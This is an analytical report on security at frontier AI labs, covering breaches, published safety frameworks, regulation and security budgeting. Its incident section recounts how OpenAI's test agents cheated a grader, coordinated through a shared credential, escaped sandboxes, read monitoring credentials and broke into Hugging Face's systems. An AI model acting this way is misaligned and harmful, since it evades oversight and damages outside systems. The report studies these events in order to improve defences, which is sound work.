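Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that the company switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

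Keeping intruders away from code and weights is a success, but it doesn't protect algorithmic insights. The Indian Express describes the Slack channels as places where employees discussed sensitive model details. If researchers discuss their work in a tool that business software can also reach, that software's security matters as much as the code repository's, however carefully Anthropic divides its own network.

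### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In both of those cases, the attackers were outsiders who reported what they found. At Hugging Face, the attackers were OpenAI's own models, and nobody had told them to attack it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could connect to the internet.

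OpenAI had given many of the sandboxes the same Artifactory credential. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave notes for one another, which required no hacking. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get online. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the later response didn't know about the notes or why they mattered.

OpenAI missed another chance a month later. On 26 June agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the following day.

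On 10 July an agent found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had left in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its models only on 20 July, after another alert.

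Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of their environment and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A different model's agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left where anyone on the network could read them. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

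The hacking began as cheating on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents already had the required answer. They kept going because the test's public code suggested that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

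Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

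The review covers nothing before 26 June, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the missed warning in May. OpenAI could also remove material, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that no review on these terms deserves to be called independent. That objection to the word is fair, but it casts less doubt on the main facts, which are embarrassing for OpenAI and which Hugging Face could check against its own records. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*.

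Anthropic has had this problem as well as OpenAI. Its models' break-ins also happened during tests, which the company had misconfigured. Playtech writes that several labs reported during 2026 that models had left their sandboxes or interacted with outside systems. A model in a misconfigured test may not need to break out of its sandbox, because the lab has left it connected to real targets.

### New flaws and open doors

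Each of the three cases combines skilled hacking with ordinary carelessness.

| Where | New flaw | Door left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, entered by Hacktron | Perhaps one in the forum's image handling, though the package was reportedly outdated | Forum logins that also worked on ChatGPT; employee accounts connected to the code repository |
| Anthropic, entered by Cathedral | Probably in suppliers' software; the details aren't public | Sensitive discussions within reach of business tools |
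| OpenAI, entered by its own agents | Several in Artifactory | A shared credential, a known Linux flaw, readable signing keys, and alerts that didn't stop the test |
| Hugging Face, entered by OpenAI's agents | At least two | Access tokens that users had published |

The agents also used a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had put an application online without requiring a login. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

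One reading of these cases is that agents make every small lapse exploitable, so labs should fix ordinary failures even more urgently than before. A human intruder might never find 14 tokens buried in a public dataset, but hundreds of agents searching at once are much more likely to, and they can share what they find. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an open model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks. Ptacek says this "is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". In Hacktron's trial, three open models couldn't reuse a working attack, which is some evidence against him, though Hacktron tested only one target and his claim was about most networks.

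The other reading is that agents give many more people advanced attack capabilities, so a lab should build stronger defences now. OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws that nobody knew about. The agents also went from access to one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, which leaves little time for people to investigate and respond. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

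The invented attack tree for stolen weights can help compare these readings. Suppose agents raise the criminal group's chance of having a working zero-day from 0.1 to 0.8, the same as a state's, and its chance of stealing a credential from 0.3 to 0.6. Everything else stays the same, including the group's chance of getting the weights out unnoticed.

| Chance that the criminal group gets the weights | Before agents | Agents supply zero-days | Agents also steal credentials |
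|---|---|---|---|
| No fixes | 16.3% | 28.3% | 38.1% |
| After tightening permissions | 6.4% | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| After halving the zero-day factor | 15.5% | 21.5% | 32.2% |
| After both | 5.4% | 12.1% | 13.4% |

Tightening permissions remains the better first fix in every column, though only by a small margin if agents improve nothing but zero-days. Before agents, it reduced the risk to 6.4%, but with agents it leaves a risk of about 20%. Even both fixes together leave a higher risk than permissions alone did before agents. In this example, the basics still come first, but a lab has less reason to stop there.

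The two readings also overlap, because a strict version of a basic control can defeat an attack that uses a new flaw. To get online, OpenAI's agents needed a service that could reach both them and the internet. Under strict network segmentation, the package store would have had no outside connection and held only software that staff had already copied in, so a flaw in it would not by itself have got the agents online. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that a lab should never rely on just one of them.

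### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI too. Brockman says that models sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search continuously for flaws, wrong settings and excessive permissions. A lab has an advantage in that search because it can give its agents the source code and the list of accounts, which an outsider has to steal or guess. One discovery can also protect many companies. Willison notes that after the Hugging Face incident, the makers of Artifactory released a version with fixes for eight flaws whose discovery was credited to OpenAI.

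Timing can undo this advantage. If OpenAI had checked its forum software with Claude Opus 4.8 on the afternoon of 23 July, it might have concluded that the image bug was hard to exploit, which would have been wrong a day later. A lab can test its defences with its own new model before release, but it usually gets access to a competitor's model at the same time as everybody else. It also can't search a supplier's software as thoroughly as its own.

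People also have to act on the problems that monitoring finds. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but people decided to let the test continue. Faster sorting of alerts wouldn't have changed that decision. A better detector would have been less useful in June than the rule OpenAI has since adopted, under which staff are expected to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

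### Agents in the threat model

A lab's threat model should list its agents alongside employees and contractors as actors with access. For each agent, the lab can record what it may read, what it may change, which credentials it holds, how long those credentials last and who can stop it. Plumb's report on Hacktron stresses the difference between reading and changing. OpenAI's staff had to accept a proposed change before it took effect. This protects the code's integrity but not its confidentiality, because someone who wants to steal an idea only needs read access.

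An agent inside a lab also closely resembles an attacker that seemed artificial in RAND's scores, one with a criminal group's hacking skills and an employee's access. The number of agents is a poor guide to what such an attacker can do. The 1,200 agents outnumber the 1,000 people in RAND's top class of operation, and they broke into two companies' systems, but they were trying to earn marks that weren't available.

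Controls for human insiders need some changes before they work on agents. Two-person approval depends on the second person being able to refuse and thinking independently of the first. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted in its written reasoning that the target was outside its task, paused, and then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents declined to take part, so copies of a model don't all behave alike, but they share their training and can share its faults. Approval for a risky action should therefore come from a person or a separate system, through a channel that the agents can't write to.

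A lab should include test environments in its list of assets, with an owner and regular reviews, and treat them as places where attacks can start. That means mapping every service a sandbox shares with the rest of the company, giving each test its own short-lived credentials, and clearing out whatever earlier agents left behind, such as the keys that agents reused on 19 July. The lab should also keep the credentials for its monitoring tools out of reach of a compromised test cluster.

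Safeguards in the model itself are harder to use here. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but a lab measuring the most a model can do has a reason to leave such safeguards off. Monitoring interferes less with the measurement. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The company improved that system with hindsight, so it may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen yet. A lab that tests dangerous abilities with the safeguards off has to rely mainly on containing the test and on having someone with the authority to end it.

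## Which attackers the companies undertake to stop

A safety framework is a company policy that lists the dangerous abilities a model might have and the protection each one requires. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. A framework contains a threat model if it names the attackers that the protection must withstand. Outsiders can't inspect a lab's network, but they can read in its framework which attackers the company has excluded.

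These promises mainly concern the theft of model weights. A company could keep nearly all of them and still lose its best algorithmic insights.

### Attackers, triggers and levels

Anthropic has published an unusually explicit list of attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The 2026 version keeps the ASL-3 protections but changes what the company promises for stronger models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses RAND's security levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies dangerous abilities as High or Critical.

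| Framework | Ability that triggers the protection | Attackers to stop | Level required | Who decides whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction, or the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and states' untargeted attacks | ASL-3 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board |
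| Anthropic, 2026 | The same help with chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | ASL-3 or better | The same two officers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Top-tier states and insiders with full access, but only as a recommendation to the industry | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation | The same two officers, with an outside reviewer for the risk report |
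| Google, 2026 | Enough help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation to cause severe harm | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | SL2+ | An internal governance body |
| Google, 2026 | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Those RAND assigns to SL3 | SL3 | An internal governance body |
| Google, 2026 | Doing the work of any AI research team at Google | Those RAND assigns to SL4 | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | An internal governance body |
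| OpenAI, 2025 | High: for example, automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No class named beside the trigger | "High" security controls | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical: for example, finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help | No class named beside the trigger | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified suitable controls | The same leaders, group and committee |

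Google introduced SL2+ in April 2026. It builds on RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders, and adds measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour.

Google justifies each level by asking who would gain from stealing the model. It argues that the people a model would help most with biological weapons probably lack the skill to steal it. That reasoning fails if a skilled thief sells the weights or posts them online, although SL2+ partly allows for this by covering well-resourced criminals.

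Google accepts that states might want the weights of a model that is good at hacking. It still considers SL2+ enough, because it expects automated defences to adapt after a theft and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. But a thief could use the model the same day, well before most companies had patched the flaws the model found.

xAI's 2025 framework aims to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's 2025 framework ties its security measures to the danger a model poses and doesn't name a class of thief. For its most dangerous category, Meta promises to prevent hacking and exfiltration as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to judge how much security it can afford.

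### OpenAI's unwritten standard

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a model with Critical abilities, the highest level, until it had specified the controls such a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out those controls.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later, it described new rules for its research systems. They require stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and network controls designed so that one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself. Monitoring now adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

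OpenAI let training and testing of Astra continue where they met the new rules and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. Whether that satisfied the promise to halt depends on whether the August rules count as the missing Critical standard, and only OpenAI judged whether they did.

The August changes mainly treat OpenAI's own models as the attacker, which is understandable because those models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considered the original, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI could also use the rewrite to specify which human attackers the High and Critical controls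 have to withstand.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an insider or combining flaws in a new way. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks from zero-days. State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques are in scope, so the same intelligence service can be in or out of scope depending on its methods.

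The boundary is hard to apply to an operation like the SVR's at Microsoft, which used simple password guessing against a specific target. Anthropic's examples of excluded attacks are sophisticated, which suggests that it means to stop simple attacks, even targeted ones. But the phrase "specifically target us" would exclude an attack like the SVR's.

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard's coverage of insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes every insider whom a state has compromised and every "sophisticated" insider, whoever they work for. An insider counts as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers only employees who would have to break in to those systems.

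Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet it. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, describes how the company put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's explanation, in the change log of its 2026 policy, is that these insiders hardly affect the harms ASL-3 is meant to prevent. One of those harms is that many people get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and adds that only a small number of employees could steal the weights. The other harm is sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which usually doesn't require theft.

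The argument about sabotage is convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker. A single employee who posted the weights online could give thousands of people a model without safeguards, much as the LLaMA leak did. The small number of employees makes such a leak less likely but no less harmful. If 50 people can reach the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is almost 5%. Anthropic might accept that risk but shouldn't treat it as zero.

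Anthropic may still have defences against attackers the standard excludes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a list of planned ASL-3 controls on its policy page, first published in October 2024. The list includes requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, planting fake weights that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and sweeping for hidden listening devices. Anthropic calls the list non-binding, so it has promised to work on these controls but has not promised that they will stop a determined engineer.

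### Promises that depend on other companies

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised that a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically would have at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from state-level thieves. In February 2026, before any of its models had officially reached that threshold, the company rewrote the policy. It moved protection against states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry and said it couldn't commit to following them on its own.

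In its post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it preferred to admit the problem. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible as evidence of how hard the top levels are. But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for these models, and RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that a rich company can't reach SL4 by itself.

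Anthropic's other reason is that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing while careless ones continue. Google similarly argues that one company's excellent security does society little good if several companies have equally good models, because a thief needs to steal only one of them.

An example supports Google's position. Suppose three labs have equally capable models, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing its weights. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is 87.5%. Making one lab perfectly secure lowers that chance only to 75%, while cutting each lab's risk to 10% lowers it to about 27%.

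The example changes if one lab is a year ahead. A thief who wants the best model then has to get it from that lab, and better security there can lower the risk from 50% to almost nothing. So the leading company has the weakest excuse for waiting. Anthropic accepts this in part. It promises that, if it has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

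The main published criticism, made in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could all lower their standards together. Google's framework, for example, lets the company accept less than its recommended security level if its security matches what others apply to similar models. If a competitor does the same, each could use the other's weak security to justify keeping its own.

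A stated exclusion is still better than a vague promise of strong security, because governments can see where a company needs help and customers know not to assume that it can keep a state out. But if nobody has to close the gap by a particular date or before a particular model, the company can use the exclusion to justify leaving it open. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap partly addresses this with public goals against which the company grades itself. According to its policy page, Anthropic had started its planned "moonshot" security research by April 2026. However, the goals aren't firm commitments, and starting research doesn't in itself protect the company against state attackers.

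### What the law adds

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have since made them compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to maintain adequate cybersecurity, among other duties. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving their framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, as published in 2025, each signatory is expected to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. Each company decides which other attackers to expect, so whether to include states is largely its own choice.

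California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, a problem that Illinois's audit law, SB 315, addresses.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The fine may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a deadline for reaching SL4 than that its security wasn't "appropriate".

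Companies have also separated their legal documents from their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California filing and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a lower threshold than in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, which covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and it isn't obvious that California could fine the company for breaking that promise.

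### Outside checks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made their frameworks much better without inventing anything new. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

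These scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest versions. They don't measure how secure the companies are. A company with good security could score badly because it publishes little, and a company could score well for a framework it doesn't follow.

Certificates provide some outside evidence. OpenAI says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that it has SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit can show that the company reviews access when it says it does, but it isn't designed to test whether an intelligence service could steal the weights.

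Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to such a test. It called for independent checks of the threat model, sample audits of whether controls worked, and regular test attacks by outside experts. The 2026 policy concentrates on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. An outside reviewer must see the full report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its security works.

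Secrecy makes checking harder even inside a company. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. The minimum is now 200 employees, a change made because the company has grown and some of the contents are too sensitive to circulate widely. This is sound compartmentalisation, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

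Outsiders mostly can't see how many people have access to the weights, which exceptions managers have approved, or what hired attackers found. A contributor to the discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the company never published the fuller list of implemented ASL-3 measures it had promised to release after RAND's study came out. The non-binding list of October 2024 doesn't settle the complaint because it describes planned measures.

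Companies have good reason to withhold some of this, because a detailed list of defences would help an attacker plan. An auditor with confidential access could avoid that problem by publishing only a rating and the class of attacker it applies to. Such ratings seem to exist already, but the public knows about the reported reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic only through unnamed sources, and the reviews' methods and full results are not public.

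## How to divide a security budget

A lab that has rated its defences honestly still has to decide how much to spend on improving them, and on what. Companies usually start from the expected annual loss, which is the chance that something goes wrong in a year multiplied by the damage it would do. A 30% chance of a $50 million breach gives an expected annual loss of $15 million. Over many years, the company's losses should average about that much per year. Labs have no such average for the theft of a frontier model by a state, because no theft of this kind has become public.

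### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned expected loss into a ceiling on spending. They split the chance of a loss into the probability that somebody attacks, t, and the probability that the attack succeeds against the existing defences, v. If a successful attack costs λ dollars, the expected loss is t × v × λ. Spending z dollars on security lowers v to some smaller number, which they write as S(z, v), so the net benefit is

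[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z.

The company should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves it, saving $200,000. The second $100,000 cuts it to a third of the original, saving only another $67,000. The best amount is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss. If the expected loss were half as large because the company was less vulnerable, the same formula would give about $41,000, or 21% of the smaller loss.

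Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas like this one, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. A later paper on the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, reports that Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many other formulas. Since 37% is a maximum, a company that treats it as a target will usually spend too much.

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, very exposed information costs so much to protect that the company does better to spend on moderately exposed information. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing once the vulnerability passes about 70%. Gordon and Loeb mention a company's plan to sell part of its business, which so many people may know about that monitoring them all would cost too much. The same could be true of a training trick that hundreds of researchers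 have already discussed on Slack, and a lab might do better to restrict access to the next one.

Several of the model's assumptions fit a frontier lab badly. It covers one period and one threat, and it assumes that the company can lower its vulnerability but can't discourage attackers. It also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, so a certain loss of $1 million is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Most importantly, it assumes that each extra dollar buys a little more security. This isn't true of a shielded building, which gives no protection if only half of it is built. If a $90 million facility would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million, and nothing cheaper would help, the facility is worth building even though it costs 90% of the expected loss.

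Gordon and Loeb accept that fixed costs can raise the optimal amount to spend on security. They also write that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks model weights are a national-security asset therefore can't use the 37% rule to limit what a lab spends on protecting them.

Gordon and Loeb have since applied the model to AI-driven attacks in a paper with Lei Zhou. According to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they still recommend a general limit of 37% and advise companies to update their estimates as new information arrives. Updating estimates this way works well for ordinary breaches, which produce plenty of information, but not for undetected thefts, because they produce none.

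### Two packages compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on that missing information. A lab can buy a package of basic controls, a package of advanced defences, or both. All figures are for one year.

| | Ordinary breach | State theft of the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before any new spending | 30% chance of losing $50 million | Probability p of losing $10 billion | |
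| Effect of the basics | Cut the risk by 60% | Cut the risk by 10% | $20 million |
| Effect of the advanced defences | Cut the risk by 5% | Cut the risk by 40% | $60 million |

Suppose p is 2%. The expected loss is then $15 million from ordinary breaches and $200 million from state theft. The basics cost $20 million and prevent $29 million of these losses, $9 million from breaches and $20 million from theft, which is a return of $1.45 per dollar. The advanced defences prevent $0.75 million from breaches and $80 million from theft, but they return only $1.35 per dollar, so the next dollar should go to the basics.

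| Value of p | Return per dollar on the basics | Return per dollar on the advanced defences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2% | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 3% | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| 5% | 2.95 | 3.35 |

The ranking of the two packages reverses when p rises above about 2.6%. As with the attack tree, two people who agree on everything about the lab can still disagree about its first project if they estimate p differently. At 1%, neither package pays for itself. The basics cost $20 million and prevent only $9 million of ordinary losses, so in this example even the case for the basics depends partly on the threat from states.

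Return per dollar is a good guide to where to spend the next dollar, but not to which package to buy when the lab can afford only one. At p = 2%, the net saving is $20.75 million from the advanced defences and $9 million from the basics. A lab with exactly $60 million would do better to buy the advanced defences, despite their lower return per dollar.

The lab could buy both packages for $80 million. If each package removes its usual share of whatever risk the other leaves, together they prevent $101.3 million of losses, which is $21.3 million more than they cost. This is the best of the three choices, although $80 million is slightly over 37% of the lab's expected loss. The 37% rule doesn't hold here because the lab can't buy part of a package.

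Nobody can observe p, the annual probability of theft. A lab has a 95% chance of going five years without a theft if p is 1%, and a 77% chance if p is 5%. Five years without a theft is therefore weak evidence for choosing between these values, which lead to opposite decisions. If every lab faced the same risk, ruling out a p above 2.6% with 95% confidence would take about 113 years of operation without a theft, added up across the labs. Five labs would need more than 22 years, and they would have to be sure of detecting every theft.

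The $10 billion is also a guess. The ranking depends only on the product of the two guesses, which is the expected loss from state theft, and the advanced defences move ahead when that loss reaches about $260 million a year. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion, p has to be about 13% for that to happen, but if it would cost $50 billion, about 0.5% is enough. People who argue about how likely a theft is may disagree instead about what the thief could do with the model.

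### What the sum leaves out

The table assumes that the advanced defences work equally well with or without the basics. This is doubtful for defences such as encrypted hardware, which a thief with the right password can bypass. Suppose that without the basics, the advanced defences reduce state theft by only 10%. Their return at p = 2% then drops from 1.35 to 0.35, and they don't rank first at any value of p. Because they cost three times as much as the basics, they can rank first only if they reduce state theft by more than three times as much as the basics do, which here means more than 30%.

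A lab can test that 30% figure by hiring people to attack the system, which is much easier than estimating p. The figure will differ between defences, because an isolated weight store depends less on good passwords than encrypted hardware does.

The sum also counts both packages as working from the first day. The basics can begin to reduce the risk within months, but a facility that takes three years to build can't reduce this year's p, so the lab needs to estimate p for the period after it opens. If the lab thinks p is 1% now but will be 5% by then, it should compare the packages at 5% when deciding whether to start building.

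Much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on people outside the lab, such as the victims of cyberattacks carried out with it. Economists call such costs externalities. Suppose that a theft costs the lab $10 billion and everyone else another $40 billion, and that p is 1%. Counting only its own losses, the lab would lose money on either package. Counting everybody's losses, the basics return $2.95 per dollar spent and the advanced defences $3.35, so both are worth buying, and the advanced defences should be bought first.

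*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a collection of papers from Gordon and Loeb's university, includes a version of their model that deals with externalities and underinvestment. The recent paper also recommends counting costs that fall on customers, partners and national security. A company could do this voluntarily, but in the example it would be spending its investors' money mainly to protect strangers. That is a reason for governments to pay for some of the advanced defences, or to require every lab to have them.

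Security also slows research, and this may cost more than the equipment. If the lab spends $5 billion a year on research and the advanced defences slow it by 1%, the lost work costs $50 million. That nearly doubles the cost of those defences and cuts their return at p = 2% to 0.73. If the basics slow research by 0.1%, their return falls only to 1.16. With these figures, the basics have the higher return at every value of p. A security chief who compares only equipment and staff costs could easily rank the two wrongly.

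OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that such delays are real. OpenAI wrote in August that its new research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and checked each paused job before letting it restart. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, who said that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safety requirements were also slowing model releases.

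These measures were mostly meant to contain OpenAI's own models, so their cost doesn't show what defences against a state would cost, although they include the kind of isolation that such defences need. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. A lab can't avoid all the friction, but it can choose which research has to wait. This partly answers the worry that tighter security would hold back safety work.

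### An order of work

Since p is unknown, a lab can start with work that makes sense at almost any value of p. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably begin on the first three of their levels today, "independent of an organization's specific threat model". Those levels include most of the measures that work against both criminals and states, such as second login checks, tight permissions and network segmentation.

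Those measures should come first because they improve the return on whatever the lab buys next. For companies that want to use AI in their security reviews, Brockman recommends starting with internet-facing services, login systems, software that deploys new code, and anything that handles sensitive information. That list would have included OpenAI's own community forum, where Hacktron got in.

Meanwhile, a small team can start on the work that takes longest, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify as physical infrastructure, personnel security and supplier checks. They advise any company that may one day need the top security levels to plan for these now, even if it won't finish for years.

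Suppose $5 million of design work now would let the invented lab use the advanced defences a year sooner. If p turns out to be 3% in that year and the basics are already in place, the advanced defences would prevent about $108 million of losses for $60 million, a gain of $48 million. The design work is worth buying if there is more than about a one-in-ten chance that p will get that high. People who disagree about whether p is 1% or 3% today could still agree to buy it. The lab can put off deciding whether to build the defences until it has to sign a construction contract.

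Once the first measures are in place, the lab should test them with a red team, a group of skilled people who attack the lab with its permission. They might start with one ordinary employee's password and try to reach the weights. The test provides evidence about Gordon and Loeb's v, the chance that an attack succeeds, but not about t, the chance that somebody attacks. It is still useful because p is the product of v and t. If better controls cut v from 50% to 10%, p falls to a fifth of its former value, whatever t is.

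A red team is usually weaker than a state's intelligence service and has less time, so a failed attack is less informative about the lab's security than a successful one. The team also needs permission to expose embarrassing weaknesses. If a test leaves out the chief executive's account, or an old system that everyone knows is weak, the resulting figure for v will mean very little.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented attack and decide what they would do at each point. Brockman recommends these exercises for working out how an attack might unfold and how the company would respond. They are cheap, and they can reveal problems that no software scan would find, such as an engineer needing permission to cut off outgoing data from a director who is asleep.

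OpenAI also tests its defences continuously, and says that teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research environment, reach the internet and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This makes sense after the Hugging Face incident. But outside testers are still worth paying for, because the same models built and repaired some of these defences and may miss the same weaknesses when testing them.

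| Work | When to start | What should change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that help against all attackers, beginning with access to weights and research | At once | Red teams stop finding ordinary ways in, so money does more elsewhere |
| Design of secure facilities, talks with chip makers, rules for vetting staff | At the same time, with a small team | A warning from an intelligence agency, or a model close to automating AI research, is a reason to start building |
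| Red-team tests and exercises | As soon as the first measures work, then regularly | A route nobody expected moves to the top of the repair list |

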